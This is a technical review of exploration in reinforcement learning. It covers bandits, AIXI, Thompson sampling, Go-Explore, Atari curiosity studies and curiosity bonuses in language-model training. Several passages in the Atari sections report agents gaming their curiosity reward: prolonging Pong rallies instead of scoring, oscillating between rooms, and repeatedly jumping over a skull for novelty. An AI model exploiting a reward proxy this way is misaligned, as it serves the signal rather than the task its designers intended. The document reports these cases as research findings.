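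The proposal is a hypothesis, and it assumes that a single number can express whatever an agent is after. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, discuss a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues showing that this assumption holds exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy five axioms, including that it can rank any two outcomes. Hamidi and Deacon object that open-ended evolution has no such ranking, since nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. Their objection is a reason to doubt that evolution as a whole maximizes a reward, but it doesn't settle whether a learner that does have a reward will explore enough.

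### The price of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the extra reward an agent can expect if it learns something before it acts. The simplest setting for calculating this value is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms. Each arm gives rewards with fixed odds, and the environment never changes.

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B gives either 1 or 0, and the agent initially treats every probability of getting a 1 as equally likely. The expected reward from the first pull of B is therefore 0.5, so an agent with only one pull should choose A.

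With two pulls, the first result can guide the second choice. If B pays, the agent's estimate of its chance rises to 2/3, and it pulls B again. If B pays nothing, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent switches to A. Trying B first is worth

$$0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.6 \approx 1.133.$$

Two pulls of A are worth 1.2, so the agent still shouldn't bother with B. Longer games change the answer:

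| Pulls in the game | Trying B first | Only A | Cost of trying B | Value of what it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

The first pull of B gives up 0.1 in expected payout however long the game is, but the agent gains more from the result when more pulls remain. With four pulls, the gain exceeds the loss, so an agent that maximizes only payouts, with no reward for learning, will explore out of purely instrumental curiosity.

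The same calculation also determines when the agent should stop trying B. If B gives no reward on the first of four pulls, the best plan is to pull A for the other three, even though B still has a 16% chance of being the better arm. The agent learns nothing from pulling A, so its beliefs don't change and it has no reason to return to B. A more patient agent would give B more chances. But if it discounts the future at all, a long enough run of bad luck will make it stop exploring permanently.

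### How a perfect planner gets stuck

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) studies agents that could be placed in any environment a computer program can simulate, including environments where some mistakes are irreversible. The agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It has unlimited computing power and always follows the plan with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs, which makes it Bayes-optimal. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and whose prior favours environments that short programs can simulate.

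Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no such agent learns to act optimally in every environment. Leike's version of the proof uses a world with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1. One action gives a reward of 0.5. The other starts a detour that gives no reward and lasts about as long as the agent's planning horizon. An agent that kept taking the detour would learn to expect almost no reward from it while the 0.5 remained available, so at some point the agent stops taking it for good.

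Now consider a second world that is identical up to that point, but where the detour then leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. In the second world, it keeps collecting 0.5 forever when it could have had 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The proof works for every prior that gives some probability to each computable environment, so choosing a better one doesn't prevent the effect.

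A bad prior can stop a reward-maximizing agent from exploring at all. Leike describes a dogmatic prior, which can hold an agent to any computable routine. Suppose the block-stacking robot's routine is to build towers of two blocks repeatedly. For every possible environment, add a twin that behaves identically while the robot keeps to its routine but gives no further reward once the robot departs from it. Give the twins 99% of the total probability. Stacking two blocks never distinguishes an environment from its twin, so the evidence the robot gathers while stacking can't reduce the 99%. The robot therefore expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from departing from its routine. As long as it expects more than that from stacking two blocks, it will never lift the lid of the box to see what is inside.

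In one of Leike's examples, an agent earns a point for each correct guess in a sequence of 0s and 1s, but a dogmatic prior keeps it in a routine that gets only every third guess right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that AIXI does not explore enough to get rid of its prior's bias. A robot rewarded for information would have a reason to lift the lid, because doing so would distinguish each environment from its twin. But if it were in one of the twin worlds, it could do nothing useful afterward.

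Planning for reward can produce enough exploration in worlds that have a finite number of states and always let the agent get back to any of them. Leike cites Hutter's proof that a Bayes-optimal agent that considers only such worlds will end up acting optimally, provided that it plans further and further ahead as time passes. If its horizon stays fixed, a dogmatic prior can trap it in suboptimal behavior even in these worlds.

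### Guarantees of enough exploration

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position, whichever environment it is in. Let $d_t$ be the gap at time $t$ between the best achievable value and the value of what the agent is actually doing. The theory uses three versions:

$$\text{strong: } d_t \to 0, \qquad \text{weak: } \frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t} d_k \to 0, \qquad \text{in mean: } \mathbb{E}[d_t]\to 0.$$

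Strong and weak optimality must hold with probability 1. A strongly optimal agent eventually stops making serious mistakes. A weakly optimal agent may keep making them forever if they take up a shrinking share of its time. An agent that is optimal in mean may also keep making them forever if they become less and less likely.

To meet any of these standards in all computable environments, an agent has to keep exploring forever, because a new opportunity may open up at any time. Each exploration must last for the agent's whole effective horizon, the stretch of future that contains nearly all the reward it is maximizing, because the payoff may come only at the end. Tor Lattimore and Hutter also showed in 2011 that no agent with a fixed, non-random rule can be strongly optimal in every computable environment.

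One way to guarantee enough exploration is to give the agent a drive to seek knowledge. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have such a drive and ignore the task reward. The information-seeking kind maximizes expected information gain about which environment it is in. It learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the value of what it does. The entropy-seeking kind maximizes the improbability of what it observes, which is equivalent to maximizing information gain if the environment is deterministic. In an environment with randomness, it seeks out noise, like the robot rewarded for prediction error.

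Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, combines AIXI with an information-seeking agent. At each decision it calculates how much information it could gain by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the plan that maximizes expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent investigates smaller and smaller uncertainties over time. BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its horizon grows more slowly than time.

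Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter achieved strong asymptotic optimality in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Their agent, Inq (short for inquisitive reinforcement learner), starts exploring at random times and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information. The guarantee holds in all computable environments if Inq plans only a limited distance ahead.

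Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores without any reward for information. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the bandit with arms A and B, it draws a possible success probability for B and pulls B if the number is above 0.6. At first this happens 40% of the time, regardless of how many pulls remain. After one failure it happens 16% of the time, and after two failures 6.4%. The probability never reaches zero, so bad luck never makes the agent give up on B completely.

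In general environments, a Thompson sampling agent draws a complete hypothesis about the world, follows the best plan for it for a whole effective horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proved that this is asymptotically optimal in mean. Leike explains the idea by sorting hypotheses into three groups. Some lead to nearly optimal plans, so drawing them does no harm. Some predict too much reward, and when the agent acts on them, it earns less than predicted, which is evidence against them. Others predict too little reward. The agent may learn nothing by acting on these, but it discovers they are wrong when it draws a good hypothesis and earns more than they predicted.

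Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because it must occasionally follow a mistaken hypothesis to the end of the horizon. Leike left open whether it is weakly optimal, but *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) lists it as weakly optimal.

The result shows that a learner with unlimited computing power doesn't need a drive such as curiosity to eventually earn as much reward as possible. Greedy planning isn't enough, but a rule that makes the learner keep returning to neglected hypotheses can be. Open-ended learning may require more, because Thompson sampling explores only actions that would be best under some hypothesis. An agent using it has no reason to study a panel of patterns if it is certain that the panel can never affect its reward. An information-seeking agent would study the panel until there was nothing left to learn.

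Asymptotic guarantees also don't ensure fast learning, since they allow any finite period of bad performance. Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified versions of these agents in a 10-by-10 maze. Agents lost 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall, and one hidden tile gave a prize of 100 points three times out of four. Over 50 runs, Thompson sampling did clearly worse than the Bayes-optimal planner, even though only Thompson sampling has the guarantee. It would pick a tile as the prize's location, then either go there and wait or, if the tile was more than six steps away, be unable to plan that far. The planner kept moving because each empty tile made the unvisited ones more likely to hold the prize.

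In the same mazes, the information-seeking agent found the prize early, ignored it and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. The entropy-seeking agents could get stuck at the prize tile, where the irregular payouts had the same effect as the random screen in the noisy TV problem.

Thorough exploration can also be disastrous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap (a situation it can't escape) in case it contains something valuable.

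### The best reward for a limited agent

Real learners can't do these calculations. No computer can find AIXI's exact best action, even with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter found that an approximately optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, which means a program can produce answers that eventually become correct, but nobody can tell when they have. They proved the same for approximately optimal information-seeking, so ideal curiosity doesn't avoid the problem. The case for a curiosity drive in real machines depends on substitutes that are easier to compute, such as surprise, visit counts or learning progress.

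Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formalized this case in 2009. They separated the designer's reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's reward, which the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the agent's reward that leads to the highest total of the designer's reward. If the agent perfectly maximizes whatever reward it receives, no other reward works better than the designer's own. Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in 2010 that a different reward becomes useful when the agent has limitations, and that the best one depends on those limitations.

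Suppose an agent playing the bandit looks only one pull ahead. With only the designer's reward, it always chooses A and earns 2.4 on average in a four-pull game. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.11 for the first pull of B, the agent tries B first and from then on pulls whichever arm looks better. It now earns 2.433 on average, not counting the bonus, which is as much as the perfect planner earns. In a two-pull game, the same bonus reduces its average earnings from 1.2 to 1.133. The perfect planner doesn't need the bonus in either game.

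Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network to search for good rewards. The network sees everything that has happened to the agent so far in its life and produces a reward at each step. Let $r_\eta$ be that reward, where $\eta$ stands for the network's weights, and let $G^{\text{life}}$ be the total of the designer's reward over the agent's life. The goal is to find the weights that maximize

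$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G^{\text{life}} \mid \text{the agent learns from } r_\eta\right].$$

Each life starts with a new, untrained agent and a new task, and only the reward network carries over. The agent learns entirely from the network's reward, $r_\eta$. The designer's reward is used to improve the network, based on an estimate of how a small change in $\eta$ would have changed the agent's learning and therefore its score.

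In the test called Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for a life of 200 episodes and moved before the next life. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting places it hadn't been. Once the agent found the goal, the network rewarded going straight there instead of exploring, since each life had only one goal. New agents learned faster with this reward than with the designer's reward, either alone or with an added bonus for rarely visited places. That bonus and the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues both kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal.

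A second test had three objects whose values changed from life to life. Object A's value ranged from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to avoid B, whose value was never positive, and to try A and C once each before returning to whichever was better. It therefore encouraged curiosity only about uncertainties that could affect the score. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open boxes containing the objects. Agents trained on the designer's reward never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

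The network developed something like curiosity without being programmed to value novelty, because curiosity raised the ordinary score over many lives. Barto supposes that evolution produced curiosity in animals in much the same way. The experiment gives some support to both sides, because ordinary reward was enough for the outer search, but the short-lived learner inside it did better with a curiosity-like drive.

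Zheng and colleagues' experiment with a learned intrinsic reward doesn't show that the drive was necessary, because they also tested RL², a method with no intrinsic reward. RL² trains a network with memory over many lifetimes to maximize the designer's reward, and the network learns when to explore as part of its policy. RL² did better than the learned reward on the original tasks, but the learned reward had an advantage when the agent changed. When the experimenters swapped left with right and up with down, the RL² policy did poorly, while new agents could still learn from the reward because it depended on where they went, not on which action took them there. The learned reward also worked for agents that used a different learning algorithm. These experiments used small grid worlds with only a few things to discover, so they show how a drive can help a limited learner but not whether such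 a learner could go on learning forever.

### Worlds that never run out of useful knowledge

Most exploration theory deals with worlds where the agent eventually knows enough. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) considers worlds where there is always something more worth knowing. In its example, a student visits a teacher every day and recites as many digits of π as they like. The student gets a reward if every digit is right and a penalty if any is wrong, and both grow with the number of digits recited. If the reward has an upper limit, then once reciting only known digits is the best choice, it stays the best choice every day after that, because the student learns nothing from reciting them and faces the same decision the next day.

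Without a limit on the payments, the student may have reason to go on guessing forever. The formal version of the game replaces π with an endless sequence of unknown numbers. In one setting, a student who knows the first $k$ numbers can collect $2^k$ dollars a day by reciting them. Alternatively, the student can add a guess at the next number, which has a one in four chance of being right. A correct guess pays $2^{k+1}$ dollars and a wrong one costs $2^k$. On average, a day of guessing brings in

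$$\tfrac14\cdot 2^{k+1} - \tfrac34\cdot 2^k = -\tfrac14\cdot 2^k.$$

Guessing every day therefore loses money on average, but never guessing again gives up the chance to double every later payment. Arumugam and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently patient student, no policy that always explores or permanently stops exploring is optimal. They propose choosing at random each day between guessing and collecting, and conjecture that the best share of days spent guessing never shrinks to zero.

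The randomness matters less than the mixture. If the game has a known last day and the student doesn't discount later payments, the best plan in this setting is to guess until six days remain and then collect. But in an endless game, the student always has a reason to keep learning, even though they want only dollars. This depends on the strong assumption that rewards can grow without limit. Arumugam and colleagues defend it with the example of a language model that looks for better answers to people's questions. They say that capping the model's reward would assume a known upper limit on how satisfied people can be.

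Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, asked which environments give a learner useful things to learn forever. They object to the definitions of Sigaud and Hughes and their colleagues because an agent can keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their own definition uses the bit-equivalent, the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn a given average reward $\rho$:

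$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown facts about the environment, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward of action $A$, and $I(\theta;A)$ is the information that the choice of action carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can raise its reward fast enough for the average bit-equivalent to grow in proportion to time. Zhu and Van Roy measure the bit-equivalent in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits.

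No bandit with a finite number of arms can be open-ended. Specifying one of $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms takes at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ nats, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed that. With 100 arms, the limit is about 4.6 nats, however long the agent plays. But if an arm always pays the same amount, which could be any real number between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals infinitely many decimal places. Almost none of them help the agent choose an arm, so an agent rewarded for information could learn a lot without improving.

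Infinitely many arms aren't enough either. If the arms are unrelated and have the same odds in advance, the average bit-equivalent after $T$ pulls is at most $\log T$, which grows too slowly.

Zhu and Van Roy then constructed an open-ended environment called the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At each step the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus some noise. Turning on an unknown switch loses 1 on average, but about 16% of the switches have positive values, and the agent can always earn more by finding another of these and adding it to the set. A short calculation gives $B_\rho = 2\rho$, so each extra unit of average reward takes at least two more nats of information.

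Plain Thompson sampling fails here. It draws a value for every switch and turns on all those with positive draws. An untested switch has a 16% chance of a positive draw, so in an endless row the method would turn on infinitely many switches, which isn't a valid action. Restricting it to the first 1,000 switches makes the action valid, but before any testing it turns on about 159 switches with an average value of −1 and loses about 159 points. This loss grows without limit as the row gets longer.

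Permanently restricting the agent to a fixed number of switches fails in another way. $M$ switches allow only $2^M$ actions, so the bit-equivalent can't exceed $M\log 2$. Once the agent has learned which of its switches are good, it has nothing useful left to learn.

The method that works is truncated Thompson sampling, which applies Thompson sampling to the first $m_t$ switches and increases $m_t$ over time. Zhu and Van Roy proved that some schedule for $m_t$ makes the average bit-equivalent grow linearly with time, and that no agent can achieve faster than linear growth. The agent gets no reward for information, novelty or progress. Instead, the schedule steers it toward new experience by continually widening the range of what it tries to learn.

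Zhu and Van Roy also describe a version of the bandit in which each payout is either 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 rises with the sum of the switch values. This version is still open-ended by their definition, which therefore doesn't require unlimited rewards. But once the agent gets a 1 in 99% of its pulls, all further learning can add at most 0.01 to its average payout. An agent that maximizes discounted reward could reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth another round of losses on untested switches. So a reward maximizer may stop exploring even in an environment where endless useful learning is possible.

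The theorem covers only bandits, where the agent's actions don't affect the situation it faces next. It also leaves the schedule to the designers. Arumugam and colleagues had tried a version of Thompson sampling that chooses what to learn next, on the simplified task of finding the first two digits of π. Plain Thompson sampling guessed both digits together and needed up to 90 attempts. The modified agent found the first digit before working on the second and needed at most 20.

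## Learners trained with and without a curiosity bonus

To test the effect of a curiosity drive, researchers train one agent on the task reward plus a curiosity bonus, train an otherwise identical agent with the bonus's weight $\beta$ set to zero, and compare their scores. The difference shows how much the bonus helped that learner, on that task, in that amount of training. It can't show that a learner with the bonus would keep acquiring skills forever, or that one without it couldn't, because every benchmark, whether a video game or a maths test, comes to an end.

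Before 2025, most of these experiments used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick movements and tries to raise the score.

### Curiosity as the only reward

In a large-scale 2018 study, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, the platform game Super Mario Bros. and two mazes. The only reward was prediction error, so the agents never received the game score. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent could have used it to learn to stay alive, which is enough for a high score in some games.

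Scores rose in many of the games anyway. Agents that measured prediction error in features that help identify their own actions outscored an agent moving at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, so the curiosity reward grows. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learns to avoid losing. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

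In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random movement, which is already a low standard. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent learned to prolong rallies instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works well in games because designers arrange them so that progress leads to new sights. If so, the high scores partly reflect the designers' work, and curiosity may be a poorer guide in environments that nobody designed for players.

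One of the mazes, which had nine rooms, allowed a direct comparison. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a single point for getting there. Agents trained on that point alone did not find the goal in any run, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents with an added curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Learning with the bonus slowed drastically when the researchers added the channel-switching television, which had nothing to do with the task.

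Burda and colleagues also tried the bonus on five Atari games with rare rewards, without tuning its weight. It raised the average score in four games and lowered it in Private Eye, from 5,020 to 3,037. The evidence is weak because each average came from three runs. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, which is what one successful run out of three would produce.

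### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge came to dominate this research. In this game, the player collects keys and avoids traps in an underground maze of rooms, and even a perfect player may take hundreds of steps between rewards. Random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for observations unlike those it has trained on, was the first method to beat the average human score in the game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues compared it with two versions of the same learning algorithm, one with no bonus and one with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames of experience.

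| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Prediction-error bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in three of the six games and little or none in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents that received only the bonus, and no game score, consistently found more than half of the rooms.

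In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with the prediction-error bonus did worse than agents trained with no bonus. The emulator occasionally repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent standing at the edge of a room couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It learned to go back and forth between two rooms because its prediction errors there kept earning it the bonus.

Random network distillation had a different weakness. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the points for opening nearer ones. The bonus for saving keys was too small, so agents discovered this plan only rarely and by accident. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans. They also noticed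 that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would often put itself in danger by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments were still rare in its experience, perhaps because they are hard to survive, so they kept earning a bonus.

### Simple random exploration across 60 games

Researchers usually introduced new bonuses alongside longer training or a better learning algorithm, which made it hard to tell what had raised the scores. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action some of the time and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. The share of random actions fell from 100%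 to 1% over the first million frames.

| Game | ε-greedy | Random network distillation | Pseudo-counts | Pathak's curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 |

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest case of a learner stalling without a curiosity bonus. The ε-greedy agent, which explores by making occasional random moves, had 780 points after 100 million frames and still had 780 after 200 million. Researchers had classed Montezuma's Revenge and four other games as hard to explore, but in those four no bonus clearly beat occasional random moves. Across the full set of 60 games, the bonuses helped in some and hurt about as much in others. Tuning two of the bonuses on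 easier games didn't change this, and neither did training for a billion frames, which Taïga and colleagues tried on a smaller set of games. The most consistent improvement came from Noisy Networks, which adds random noise to the agent's network and gives no bonus for novelty.

In the game Venture, scores without a bonus depend heavily on the learner. The agent without a bonus in the random network distillation experiments scored 0, while Rainbow scored 1,592 without one, after about a tenth as much experience. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory may partly replace the bonus that earlier agents needed. Rainbow stores its experience and most often replays the moments that its value estimates got most wrong, so it can learn a lot from a single lucky success. Surprise therefore still influences which experiences Rainbow learns from, even though it earns no reward for seeking surprise.

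The comparison may underrate the bonuses, because Taïga and colleagues tested each one without the techniques its inventors had combined with it. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), they acknowledge that some of these techniques were critical to random network distillation's original score. Their results are good evidence that adding a bonus to a strong learner doesn't help in general, but weaker evidence of what the best complete system with a bonus could do.

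### Returning to stored states

A bonus can also fail because the agent forgets how to get back to a promising place, or because its own exploratory moves throw it off course on the way there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, designed a family of algorithms called Go-Explore to fix these two problems. The basic version shrinks each game image to a coarse grey picture and treats images that look the same as one cell. It keeps an archive with one saved state for each cell it has reached. The program then repeats a simple loop:

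1. Pick a cell from the archive and restore the game to the state saved there.
2. Take up to 100 random actions.
3. Add every new cell to the archive. If the actions led to a known cell by a better route, with a higher score or fewer steps, replace the old route with the new one.

A neural network then learns to imitate the best routes while the game adds random disturbances, so the final agent doesn't depend on repeating an exact sequence of moves.

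Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against a previous record of 11,618. The preprint *Go-Explore* (2019) put the best curiosity-driven methods at about 11,500. In Pitfall!, where no earlier algorithm had scored any points under the same test conditions, Go-Explore reached 6,954. It beat the average human in all eleven of the hard games that Ecoffet and colleagues chose. Go-Explore had the advantage of restoring saved games, which a physical robot couldn't do. However, a version that had to play its way back to each cell scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge, with the help of cells based on the agent's room, position and keys.

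An experiment with a simulated robot arm compared Go-Explore with curiosity more directly. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a given shelf, and it got a reward only for complete success. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. A version with a count-based novelty bonus, using the same cells as Go-Explore, also found none and never learned to grasp the object reliably, although it had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore needed for its search. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the agents trained on them succeeded in 99% of attempts.

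Go-Explore has no curiosity bonus, but its archive has much in common with one. The program adds a cell to the archive when it first reaches that cell, and a visit count would identify the same cell as new. One version for Montezuma's Revenge was also more likely to restart from cells whose neighbours were missing from the archive, which sent the search to the edge of explored territory. Novelty therefore steers the search through the rule that selects data. The archive counts as intrinsic motivation in the broad sense, which isn't limited to rewards. Go-Explore's success is strong evidence that a learner doesn't need a novelty reward, but it supports the weaker claim that something must steer a learner toward new experience.

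The scores also show why a benchmark can't measure open-ended learning. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit in Montezuma's Revenge, one agent often scored over 40 million points, playing for the equivalent of about 58 hours. It had completed the game long before that, so its score kept growing even when there was little left to learn.

Around the same time, DeepMind's Agent57, which does use a novelty bonus, beat human scores on the standard set of 57 Atari games. Ecoffet and colleagues note that its tests were easier because the games were mostly predictable. Because both kinds of system had done so well, the games could no longer show which approach was necessary.

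### Exploration learned from reward alone

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked whether an agent could learn to explore without a bonus or built-in randomness. They expected this to require three things: tasks that recur, so that information stays useful; a memory of earlier attempts; and training that credits actions for rewards in later attempts. They then removed each in turn.

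The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model trained to estimate the reward each action would bring. Its input was a record of its recent actions, observations and rewards, up to a fixed number of tokens (the units a language model reads). The two tasks were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in it, where the agent earned more for reaching the goal in fewer steps. In the main experiment, each bandit or grid stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes before a new one replaced it. In the results, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random, and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the best actions from the start.

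| Average episodes per task | Thompson sampling, bandit | Transformer, bandit | Transformer, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With 30 episodes per task, the transformer language model did better than Thompson sampling. This isn't very surprising, because Thompson sampling aims at good long-run results and these games were short. On the grid, the agent visited a wide range of squares in the first episodes and later concentrated on routes to the goal. Some runs went wrong when the agent kept walking into a wall, or found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

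The drop to 0.043 when tasks don't recur is weaker evidence than it looks, because if every bandit disappears after one pull, no agent can use what it learns, and even a perfect planner would average about 0. The intermediate rows are more informative because they show that the transformer gains more as the information stays useful for longer.

Memory mattered too, although more of it wasn't always better:

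| Memory in tokens | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

Agents needed a longer memory in the grid because its episodes take more steps. Rentschler and Roberts treat a low total reward as a sign that the agent has stopped exploring. But an agent with a 32-token memory also can't use what it found, so a low reward alone doesn't show that it stopped exploring.

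In the third condition, the researchers trained the agent to maximize reward only within the current episode. Its score on the grid fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but its score on the bandit hardly changed. The bandit result is odd, because an agent trained to maximize only the reward from the next pull has no reason to give up reward for information. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the transformer's estimates vary with small details of its recent history, almost as if they were drawn at random from a range of plausible values. Choosing the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. They admit that they have no theory for this. If they are right, some of the exploration came from unsteady estimates rather than from learning that information leads to more reward later.

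The biggest limitation is that all the training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random. Before each test, the researchers also filled the agent's memory with more records of random actions. Random choices soon cover a three-armed bandit or a small grid, but a robot arm that moves at random will almost never stack three blocks, so its records would contain no example of exploration leading to reward. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when to explore from reward alone if someone else has gathered varied experience for it. None of the agents had a curiosity bonus, so the results don't show whether one would have helped.

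### Bonuses in language-model training

Much of the recent work on exploration bonuses concerns language models that learn to reason. In the usual method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Models trained this way often settle on one style of solution early in training. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen attempts to improve their exploration, including random network distillation and rewards for solutions that differ in meaning from earlier ones.

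The older bonuses don't carry over easily to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that simple visit counts don't suit the enormous number of possible texts, while prediction-based bonuses need extra networks that are awkward to add to a large model. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried counting by converting each solution to a list of numbers and sorting the lists into cells, but most solutions landed in the same few cells or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished them.

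They turned instead to the model's surprise at its own writing. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, the bonus for a solution $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$ is

$$B(q,o) = -\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q).$$

An unusual solution has a high $B$. Paying the model this amount directly would encourage it to write strange nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limited the bonus. With $r$ as the reward for the answer, the total reward is

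$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\, \alpha B\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ caps it, and $\omega$ usually shrinks during training. If $\kappa$ is 4 and $\omega$ is 1, a correct answer worth 1 point can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise no higher than −0.75. Dai and colleagues proved that the bonus strengthens unusual correct solutions more than familiar ones, and weakens confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. They also tested a second bonus based on how much several estimates of the expected reward disagree.

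Models trained with the curiosity bonuses scored about 3 percentage points higher on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, than models trained with the same algorithms but no bonus, or roughly one extra problem out of the 30 set each year. The gain shows that a bonus can help a language model find correct answers, but these bonuses are very restricted. Because of the cap, a solution with a task reward of zero gets no bonus, however unusual it is. The model also earns the bonus for writing something improbable, whether or not it learns anything. *Count Counts* (2025) similarly limits its count-based bonus, keeping only the strongest signals and scaling them down so that they don't outweigh the reward for correct answers.

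In contrast, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training without a curiosity bonus did more to extend what an agent could solve. The agent answered questions by looking up paragraphs of text. One version earned 1 point for an exactly correct answer and nothing else. The other could earn an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. All other settings were the same, but the comparison isn't clean because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. The bonus may have had little to add because the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches on each problem before this training began, which gave the plain reward plenty of variety to select from.

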